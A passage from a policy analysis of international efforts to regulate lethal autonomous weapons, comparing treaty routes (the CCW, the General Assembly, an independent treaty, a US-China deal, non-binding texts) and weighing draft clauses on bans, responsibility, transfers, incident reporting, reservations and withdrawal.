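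India shows why a vote in favor is weak evidence that a government would sign a treaty. It voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025, but this shift reflected changes in the wording more than greater support for a treaty. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2024) defended the abstention by arguing that the GGE was already dealing with the subject. The mission's *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025) made the same argument but thanked the sponsors for accommodating India's concerns.

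The United States voted yes in 2023 but joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in voting no in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). It opposed a binding treaty throughout.

The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states are outside it. They can vote in New York but have no say in a consensus in Geneva. A yes vote also doesn't commit a government to anything, and a government that casts one may want a binding protocol, a set of guidelines or simply more talks.

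Support is smaller by other measures. More than 100 states called for new law at the November conference, The Guardian reported, and seven put their names to the proposal to start negotiating it. The number that would ratify a treaty is unknown and would depend on its terms. A government might join a ban on unpredictable weapons but refuse one that keeps its air defenses from firing automatically.

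### A protocol by consensus

The main argument for staying in the CCW is its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties and say they prefer it to other forums. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric, who were among those pushing hardest for a treaty, also turned to the CCW first. In August, they wrote that its November conference "offers the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

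CCW parties have also acted early in the past, banning blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them widely. The ICRC cites this ban as a precedent, but armies would find autonomous drones harder to give up. The Guardian observed that the CCW has adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years. That omits the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants, which is mainly about clearing up after a war.

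Each state decides separately whether to accept a CCW protocol, so Russia could let others adopt one by consensus without joining it. Russia may still prefer to block a protocol, because it would give courts, allies and critics a standard for judging Russian weapons, and might influence how other states interpret existing law.

Panama pointed to Article 8 of the convention as a possible way around a blocked mandate. The article allows a majority of the parties to call a special conference, open to all states, to consider a new protocol. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could start the negotiations, but Russia could still try to prevent an agreement.

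### A majority vote or an independent treaty

The General Assembly can call a negotiating conference by majority vote and let that conference adopt a treaty the same way. It approved negotiations on nuclear weapons in December 2016, and the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following July. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty.

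The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, was negotiated by consensus but adopted by majority vote. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013, supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later with more than 150 votes. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020, but Russia and India never did. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could use this method in 2028 if the GGE produces a good text and one or two governments block it. The text would already reflect months of bargaining with the military powers, although they might resent losing their veto and refuse to join.

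A group of willing states can also negotiate outside the UN. After the CCW had agreed only on restrictions for anti-personnel mines, Canada invited governments in October 1996 to negotiate separately. They adopted the text of a ban in September 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted a ban 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited those 15 months in November when she rejected the American proposal of five years.

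The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly and are strict, partly because the states most attached to these weapons stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia was already using them, and neither government broke a treaty by doing so. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russia.

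This is a worrying precedent for autonomous weapons, which those same countries may want for the same border. A treaty that bans only some uses and allows the rest under mission limits would restrict them less than the landmine ban did.

Several governments also fear that a second forum would undermine the talks in the CCW. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive, and in 2024 it said a resolution on the subject pursued "an unacceptable goal" (Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024)). South Africa's objection carries more weight because it wants a negotiating mandate. It warned against moving the talks outside the CCW because this could deepen divisions.

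The cluster munition talks support both sides of this argument. Four months after Norway's process began, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW, so the outside talks seem to have put useful pressure on it. But the CCW negotiations collapsed in 2011, largely because states that had joined the new ban refused to endorse a weaker protocol alongside it, and the military powers outside the ban were left with no new rules on cluster munitions.

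### Agreements between major powers and non-binding texts

The United States and China could agree on a rule much faster than 128 states could, and their rule would cover two of the countries doing most to develop military AI. So far they have only an oral understanding, which the two governments describe differently. In Geneva, American diplomats mentioned the Trump–Xi talks but declined to accept a binding treaty.

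An agreement between two governments can be precise and may be easier to verify, since each side has to satisfy only one rival. It would suit nuclear decisions and attacks on warning systems better than battlefield drones, because Russia, Israel, Turkey and Iran all make or use armed drones and would not be bound by it. It would also depend on relations between the two governments, so a trade dispute could end it.

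Non-binding texts are the quickest to write. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. They promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, train users and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed in November 2023 did not, so diplomats evidently bargain over non-binding wording too.

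Support for such texts can shrink. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China backed a call to action. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

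Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a further text, a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Most of the governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva belong to the G20, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey. But Burnham's proposal concerns AI in general, and a leaders' statement that humans must stay in control would give a commander little extra guidance unless it specified a decision and a deadline.

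A non-binding text is still useful when it sets out specific actions. Governments could agree to report accidents, exchange their methods of legal review or deposit fingerprints of engagement records. India and the United States both asked in September for exchanges on national practice. These could begin in 2027 even if governments have not decided whether the final instrument will be binding.

### Comparing the routes

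| Route | Time to an agreed text | Likely members | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | 2028 at the earliest | Could include every major military power | Binding, but limited to what the most reluctant state accepts |
| General Assembly conference | Under a year once a majority calls it, if the nuclear ban is a guide | Open to all states; few military powers | Binding, potentially strict |
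| Independent treaty | About 11 and 15 months in the two precedents | States that already want rules | Binding, probably the strictest |
| US–China agreement | Weeks or months, if both leaders want it | Two | Depends on whether they write it down and verify it |
| Non-binding text | Months | From a few dozen states to most of the world | No legal force |

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off between membership and strength. Suppose the states willing to join an independent treaty carry out 20% of the world's attacks with autonomous weapons, and the treaty prevents 90% of their harmful attacks. If harmful attacks make up the same share of every state's attacks, the treaty prevents 18% of harmful attacks worldwide. A CCW protocol that covers 90% of attacks but prevents only 20% of the harmful ones among them also prevents 18%.

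However, the parties may never agree on a protocol. If the chance that they do is one in three, its expected benefit falls to 6%, and it would have to prevent 60% of its members' harmful attacks to match the independent treaty. The independent treaty may also influence states that stay out, for example because their allies refuse to join operations that use banned weapons. If this influence led outsiders to avoid even 10% of their harmful attacks, the treaty's benefit would rise from 18% to 26%.

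The real values are unknown, but the calculation shows that the case for the CCW depends on whether the military powers would accept a rule that changes their conduct. If they would accept only a restatement of existing law, as in the draft "framework protocol", their membership is worth much less.

States that want binding rules would probably do best to work in the GGE until 2028 while openly preparing a conference outside the CCW for 2029. Robert in den Bosch, then the group's chair, warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed (The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). A credible plan for such a treaty gives reluctant governments a reason to bargain, because they would prefer a text they helped write to one written without them. The plan loses its value if supporters start the conference so early that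 nobody puts effort into the GGE, or postpone it whenever CCW members ask for two more years.

### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

The first is procedural. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says that the November 2025 annual meeting of the CCW's parties lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate. If the GGE spends its first session of 2027 arguing about whether observers may speak, it will probably not finish by 2028. More than ten meeting days a year and separate groups for technical questions would suggest that the United States wants the work to succeed.

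The first full draft will be the next sign of whether the talks could produce binding rules. If the chair uses "must" only where existing law already imposes a duty, the draft will be a guide to that law. New duties, such as a compulsory limit on how long a mission can last, would show that at least the chair thinks binding rules are possible. China's response will matter most, because Russia would find it harder to block a protocol alone if China decided that conditions were ripe.

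The wording of the next UN General Assembly resolution will be a better sign of progress than the number of votes. The resolution would create a second route to a treaty if it set dates, a budget and voting rules for a conference, but not if it only appealed to the CCW again. Supporters such as Austria or Brazil could also invite countries to a treaty conference without the Assembly. That would be a serious step, especially if drone-producing countries such as France, Germany, South Korea or Ukraine agreed to attend.

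The CCW's parties usually hold their annual meeting in November, and the United States elects a president on November 7, 2028. The American delegates who help decide whether the instrument should be binding may therefore represent an administration with only weeks left in office, and the next administration could change the American position.

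## Drafting treaty clauses that states will join and keep

After the November conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged governments to aim for "the strongest possible" instrument, A News reported. But governments can refuse to join a strict treaty, attach reservations when they join, or leave when war seems likely. Drafters therefore have to weigh what each clause would require against how many states would accept and keep it.

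### The published drafts

Two groups of states published rival texts before the GGE adopted its set of elements. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by Argentina and ten other states, is a short treaty drafted as a sixth protocol to the CCW. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, explains how states should apply existing law. The table compares them with the GGE's draft of December 2025.

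| Subject | Argentina and ten other states | The six states | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control | Weapons designed to attack civilians, always cause excessive harm, or act outside commanders' responsibility | Use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit |
| Regulation | Human control throughout a weapon's life, registers, risk assessments | Testing, training, possible limits on targets, time and area | Mission limits, deactivation, testing, training |
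| Transfers | Banned for prohibited weapons | No clause | States refrain from transferring weapons that cannot comply |
| Incident and compliance reports | Yearly compliance reports, circulated to all parties | Incident reports inside each state | Incident reports inside each state |
| New legal duties | Yes | None | Left open |

All three texts combine bans on some weapons or uses with rules for the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The campaign groups Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked in November for a protocol with the same structure.

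The disagreement is over what to ban. The six states would ban only what IHL already rules out. Like the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) insists on also prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

The Argentine-led draft bans a weapon if it is designed to attack outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with IHL or "the dictates of public conscience". Read literally, this bans only weapons that meet both conditions, so a weapon outside such control would remain legal as long as its use met those standards. The sponsors probably wanted either condition to be enough, in which case the "and" should be "or".

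### Purpose and main obligations

A purpose clause affects how courts and governments read the rest of a treaty. It could state that the treaty only clarifies existing law. The six states took this approach, and their last article provides that the text neither creates nor removes any legal obligation. The United States argued in 2024 that IHL already supplies the framework of prohibitions and regulations. This purpose is the easiest for military powers to accept, but it gives them little reason to act differently because their duties stay the same.

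Drafters could instead present the clause as new protection. Argentina and its partners refer to "serious ethical, legal, humanitarian and security risks". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria defended adding to the law in an earlier round of talks by pointing out that the Convention on Cluster Munitions had done so and that making law is states' job.

A third option is to make human control the treaty's stated purpose. The ICRC has argued that human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty even if the treaty does not list it as a requirement. Negotiators who cannot get "human control" into the binding articles could therefore still influence how the treaty is interpreted by putting the term in the purpose clause.

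The obligations can cover use alone or also development and production. A ban on use is easier for states to accept because their armies can continue their research. A wider ban stops a weapon before soldiers come to rely on it, but its drafters must explain how to recognize a forbidden weapon in a laboratory.

Delegates also argued over wording in September 2026, when Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used". According to the United Nations transcript, Norway conceded that the two mean more or less the same but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it shows the two-tier structure. Supporters of a ban could give up "prohibited" without losing much, but "in all circumstances", which India also wanted to remove, matters more. Without it, a government could more easily claim an exception for an emergency.

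### Responsibility of commanders and states

The drafts keep responsibility with people and states, but they are less helpful when a commander acts carefully and the weapon fails. The six states' text requires reliance on a weapon's autonomous functions to be in good faith and consistent with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. If the commander of the invented example unit signs a permit based on a tested error rate of one in a thousand, and a munition hits a bus, the commander has probably committed no crime.

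A treaty could deal with such cases in several ways:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Restate that commanders and states are responsible | Nearly every state already agrees | Victims of an honest mistake may receive nothing |
| Require criminal penalties for serious violations | Deters reckless approvals; the CCW's amended mine protocol has a similar duty | Prosecutors must usually prove intent, which is rare in accidents |
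| Require the state to pay for harm outside a mission's limits, whoever was at fault | Victims need not prove who made the mistake | Armies would fear many claims and might hide incidents |

Space law offers a model for requiring compensation without proof of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Moscow paid three million Canadian dollars. The analogy is limited because satellites rarely hit anyone, while weapons are meant to cause damage. Armies would more readily accept a duty to pay if it covered only attacks outside the approved area, time or target types.

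The Argentine-led draft also calls for registers that make developers and manufacturers accountable along with the chain of command. This would help if a company hid bad test results from a commander.

Negotiators will have to define "accountable". In September, Russia wanted to say that people are both responsible and accountable, and that neither quality can pass to a machine. The American delegate asked for time, because "accountable" could mean the same as "responsible" or could refer to punishing people who break the rules.

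### Transfers and existing stockpiles

The GGE's drafts had a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed it on September 3, the day before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. At least nine delegations regretted or questioned the deletion. Germany said for the record that it still considers these subjects an integral part of future negotiations.

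A future clause could ban all transfers of prohibited weapons, as the blinding-laser protocol does. It could also set conditions on the sale of permitted ones, such as removing a munition's autonomous mode before delivery. Armenia and India wanted the GGE's text to address diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the approved buyer. The United States, Russia and India are not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, so leaving the subject to that treaty would be simplest but would not bind them. Any clause has to cover software, because an exporter could otherwise deliver a remotely operated drone and send the autonomous mode later as an update.

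Stockpiles raise a similar problem. The landmine treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stocks, and the cluster munition treaty gives eight. Destruction is expensive but hard to reverse. If a munition has two modes and only one is forbidden, a state could instead delete that mode. This would be far cheaper, but engineers could quickly restore the mode. A treaty could also exempt weapons already in service, which would attract states with large arsenals but protect the weapons most likely to be in use.

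One reasonable compromise is to require states to destroy weapons that have no lawful mode and modify the rest, with a deadline for both. States would also want to keep a few banned weapons to develop defenses against them. According to United Nations records, Australia accepted the deleted paragraph on the understanding that a treaty would set out such exceptions. A numerical limit on those samples would be easier to check than the December draft's "minimum quantity necessary."

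### Incident reports

Under the December draft, states must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may violate IHL. Armies could readily accept this because they would not have to share the reports with anyone else. But the rule would miss many useful warnings. If a munition mistakes an abandoned farm truck for a rocket launcher and nobody is hurt, the army may conclude that no violation occurred and not report it, even though the same fault could kill civilians later.

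The Argentine-led draft would have parties report on their compliance every year and circulate the reports before an annual conference. Annual reports show trends, but they are too slow to warn of a dangerous fault in software that several countries use. A treaty could also require prompt notice of serious incidents, for example within 72 hours. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It does not oblige them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which suggests they would strongly resist having to report incidents with weapons in combat.

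States also disagree about whether incident reporting concerns other states. On September 3 the chair shortened the paragraph on incidents to avoid interfering in internal matters. Ukraine had argued earlier that the duty to suppress and investigate violations "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state". A treaty could combine these approaches by requiring full domestic reports, yearly totals for other parties, and a prompt warning when a fault might affect weapons another party uses.

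### Numbers and technical updates

A treaty could require limits on the duration and area of every mission without giving figures. This would suit different weapons and terrain, but a commander could comply by setting a limit of one month and 10,000 square kilometers. Putting figures in the main text would prevent that. However, a limit that suits today's munitions may be pointless or unworkable in ten years, and treaties are slow to amend.

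States have put numbers in weapons treaties before. The blinding-laser protocol defines permanent blindness partly by a score on an eye test. The technical annex to the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996 allows no more than 10% of certain mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism to disable those that fail, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. States could take up to nine years to meet some of the annex's requirements.

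An annex helps most if it has its own amendment procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for making some technical changes without a new round of ratifications. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, the convention's parties used it to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect about 20 months after it was first proposed, which is fast for a treaty but slow compared with how quickly software changes. The Argentine-led draft allows for a technical annex "to be updated on a regular basis" but does not explain how.

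For autonomous weapons, the main text could require every mission to have limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. An annex would set the figures for each class of weapon, such as two hours for a munition that searches for vehicles. A change to a figure would take effect after a year unless, for example, a quarter of the parties objected. If fewer did, the states that had objected would have to follow the new figure or leave the treaty. Letting each objector keep the old figure would attract more states but leave allies fighting together under different rules.

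### Police and armed groups

The CCW covers wars between states and, for the many parties that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It does not cover riots or ordinary policing. A protocol with no special wording would therefore leave police free to use weapons forbidden to soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does this with tear gas, banning it as a method of warfare but permitting it for riot control.

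The landmine treaty avoids the gap because each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. In September, Ukraine asked whether the GGE's paragraph on manufacture and stockpiles meant the same thing and, if so, wanted the same words. That wording would suit a ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it would suit mission limits, because those limits assume a military commander and a military target. States that refuse to discuss policing in a treaty on war could deal with it in a separate human rights agreement, but police might buy the weapons before those talks finished.

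Armed groups cannot join the CCW, although its 2001 amendment requires each party to a civil war to apply the rules. Governments worry that such wording makes rebels look legitimate, and rebels may see no reason to obey a treaty they did not write. Geneva Call, a Swiss organization, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could encourage similar pledges and require states to punish anyone who supplies forbidden weapons.

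### How many states must join before the treaty takes effect

None of the three drafts has articles on entry into force, reservations or withdrawal. A CCW protocol does not strictly need them because the convention has default rules. Under those rules, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound. That number is well within reach. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 CCW parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

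A government that fears falling behind its rivals would prefer to wait until the major powers have joined, but if a treaty can take effect only after certain named states ratify it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect 30 years later. Even if each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If a treaty named only five powers, each with an even and likewise independent chance of ratifying, the chance would be about 3%.

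States can soften such a condition. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone let governments waive its demanding conditions, so the rules applied early for those that did. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise take effect after 20 ratifications but delay its most burdensome duty, such as sharing sealed engagement records, until certain rivals had also joined. The willing states could then start applying the other rules without giving Russia or any other power a veto.

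### Reservations

A reservation lets a state join a treaty without accepting part of it. The CCW does not forbid reservations, so international law allows any that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. When the United States joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use such weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause less harm than other weapons.

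The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions allow no reservations. This holds all parties to the same rules, but it may also keep some governments from joining. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow reservations to the figures in its annex, but not to its bans or its duty of human approval.

Even if a treaty forbids reservations, governments can still announce how they interpret it. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the GGE adopted its elements that it understood "must" to bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It added that accepting the wording did not mean recognizing it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. A treaty should therefore state that its duties are new and apply equally to every party.

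### Answering a violation in kind

When an enemy breaks the rules, a party may want to do the same. States have tried three approaches:

| Approach | Precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules apply only if everyone fighting has joined | The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare | One small non-member could formally release all the others, as happened in the First World War |
| A party may reply in kind | Reservations by many states to the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas | States kept gas to deter its use, and the main powers did not use it on European battlefields in the Second World War |
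| The rules apply whatever the enemy does | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Parties destroyed their declared stocks, but some governments still used chemical weapons |

The gas precedent is the best argument for letting states reply in kind to a violation, since fear of retaliation probably helped restrain them from using gas. But such replies can endanger civilians who did not choose the tactics. If one army let its munitions search for targets for eight hours instead of two, an opponent that did the same would expose more civilians to misidentification, perhaps including its own citizens in occupied towns. A treaty could therefore forbid replies that loosen the limits on attacks but let a party stop sharing data with a state that has cheated.

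### Withdrawal and the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on December 27, 2025, followed by Finland on January 10, 2026 and Poland on February 20. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in. The treaty still has about 160 parties, but the states that left were those most likely to need landmines.

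The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal and does not let a party leave while it is engaged in an armed conflict. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. A withdrawal clause can delay a government's exit and require it to give reasons, but it can do little to stop a government that believes its country's survival is at stake.

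Notice of withdrawal would matter more for software than for mines. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, so leaving the mine ban treaty did not give it a usable stock. A state that had only deleted an autonomous mode could reinstall it on the day it left, and its neighbors might expect this and prepare to do the same.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice | Reassures exposed states that they can leave | Gives rivals little time to respond |
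| One year's notice, and no exit during a conflict (the CCW's rule) | Keeps the rules in place when civilians need them most | A threatened state may leave early, before a war starts |
| No exit for the first ten years | Makes early promises credible | May put off states with hostile neighbors |

The CCW's withdrawal rule is a sensible default. Drafters can do more to keep states in the treaty by reducing their reasons to leave, for example by letting border states keep autonomous defenses against missiles.

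### Why some arms limits last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared successful and failed limits on weapons across history. They argue that states are more likely to want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, and more likely to keep the limit when it is clear, others can see violations, and few states need to cooperate.

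The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and forbids their transfer. For other lasers, such as rangefinders, it requires feasible precautions against blinding but exempts accidental cases. It is therefore an early example of a treaty that combines a ban with regulation. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have fielded such weapons widely since.

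That record does not prove that the protocol caused the restraint. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers and might have lost interest anyway. The protocol's narrow wording also made it easy to join, but that wording has the weakness of any test that depends on the designer's intentions.

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's conditions to two possible rules. The ratings for blinding lasers are based on three decades of experience, while the others are predictions by analogy.

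| Rule | Military value given up | Is the line clear? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on blinding lasers | Low | Fairly | Sometimes, from injuries |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Moderate, and possibly rising | Fairly | Sometimes, from wreckage and victims |
| Mission limits for other autonomous weapons | Moderate | Only if the treaty gives figures | Rarely without records |

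On these criteria, the ban on targeting people has the better chance of lasting.

Comparisons with nuclear treaties need even more caution. Fujimoto and Benz, who favor learning from nuclear arms control, cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it may change considerably while governments are still negotiating. The last difference is another reason to put technical figures in an annex.

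### Whether a treaty restrains states outside it

Critics argue that a treaty binds only the states that obey it, and the experience with landmines supports this. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and its neighbors concluded that their own restraint had become dangerous. Obeying a treaty does put a state at a disadvantage against such an opponent.

Supporters reply that treaties also change what outsiders do. There is evidence of this for norms, markets and allies:

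- More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about 40 have stopped, including Israel, which never joined the ban. The test-ban treaty is not in force, yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.
- Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. It cited the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales.
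- After Norway and Britain banned cluster munitions, the United States removed its stocks from both countries.

None of these cases shows the effect of a treaty separately from other causes. Nuclear powers, for instance, may refrain from test explosions partly because they can maintain their weapons without them. The pressure also weakened in wartime, when the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. States outside the treaties therefore seem to follow these norms mostly when they give up little by doing so.

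Markets would probably restrain autonomous drones less than they restrained cluster munitions, because many small companies can build the drones from commercial parts. Allies may have more influence. A treaty could bar its parties from hosting forbidden weapons or taking part in attacks with them. But it would have to allow joint operations with non-members, as the cluster munition treaty does, or most NATO countries would stay out.

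### A short threshold clause

The following clause uses the GGE's definition, which already excludes attacks on specific targets that people have chosen. Bold type marks the words that states would dispute.

> Before an autonomous weapon system attacks, a named human must approve the mission and limit its target types, area, duration and number of engagements. That person must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. If feasible, people must stop an attack that becomes unlawful. These rules apply in all circumstances.

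| Words | Likely objection | Likely counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| "named human" | Large operations have many decision-makers | "A responsible chain of command" |
| "must" | Turkey reads it as covering only existing duties; the United States wanted it out of the paragraph on legal reviews | "Should", or "in accordance with existing obligations" |
| "number of engagements" | A cap could leave troops undefended in a large attack | No cap, or a cap only in the annex |
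| "anticipate" | The United States had technical concerns about the GGE's paragraph on this | The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks |
| "if feasible" | It weakens the duty; Sri Lanka objected to similar wording | Delete the words |
| "in all circumstances" | India and Russia opposed the phrase in the GGE's text | Delete the phrase |

The words "if feasible" would be the hardest to settle. Keeping them would allow munitions that nobody can recall, but removing them would forbid most attacks under heavy jamming, and many states would refuse to join. Negotiators could keep the words and add a numerical limit to the annex, such as the model permit's rule that a munition may attack for only 15 minutes after losing its link.
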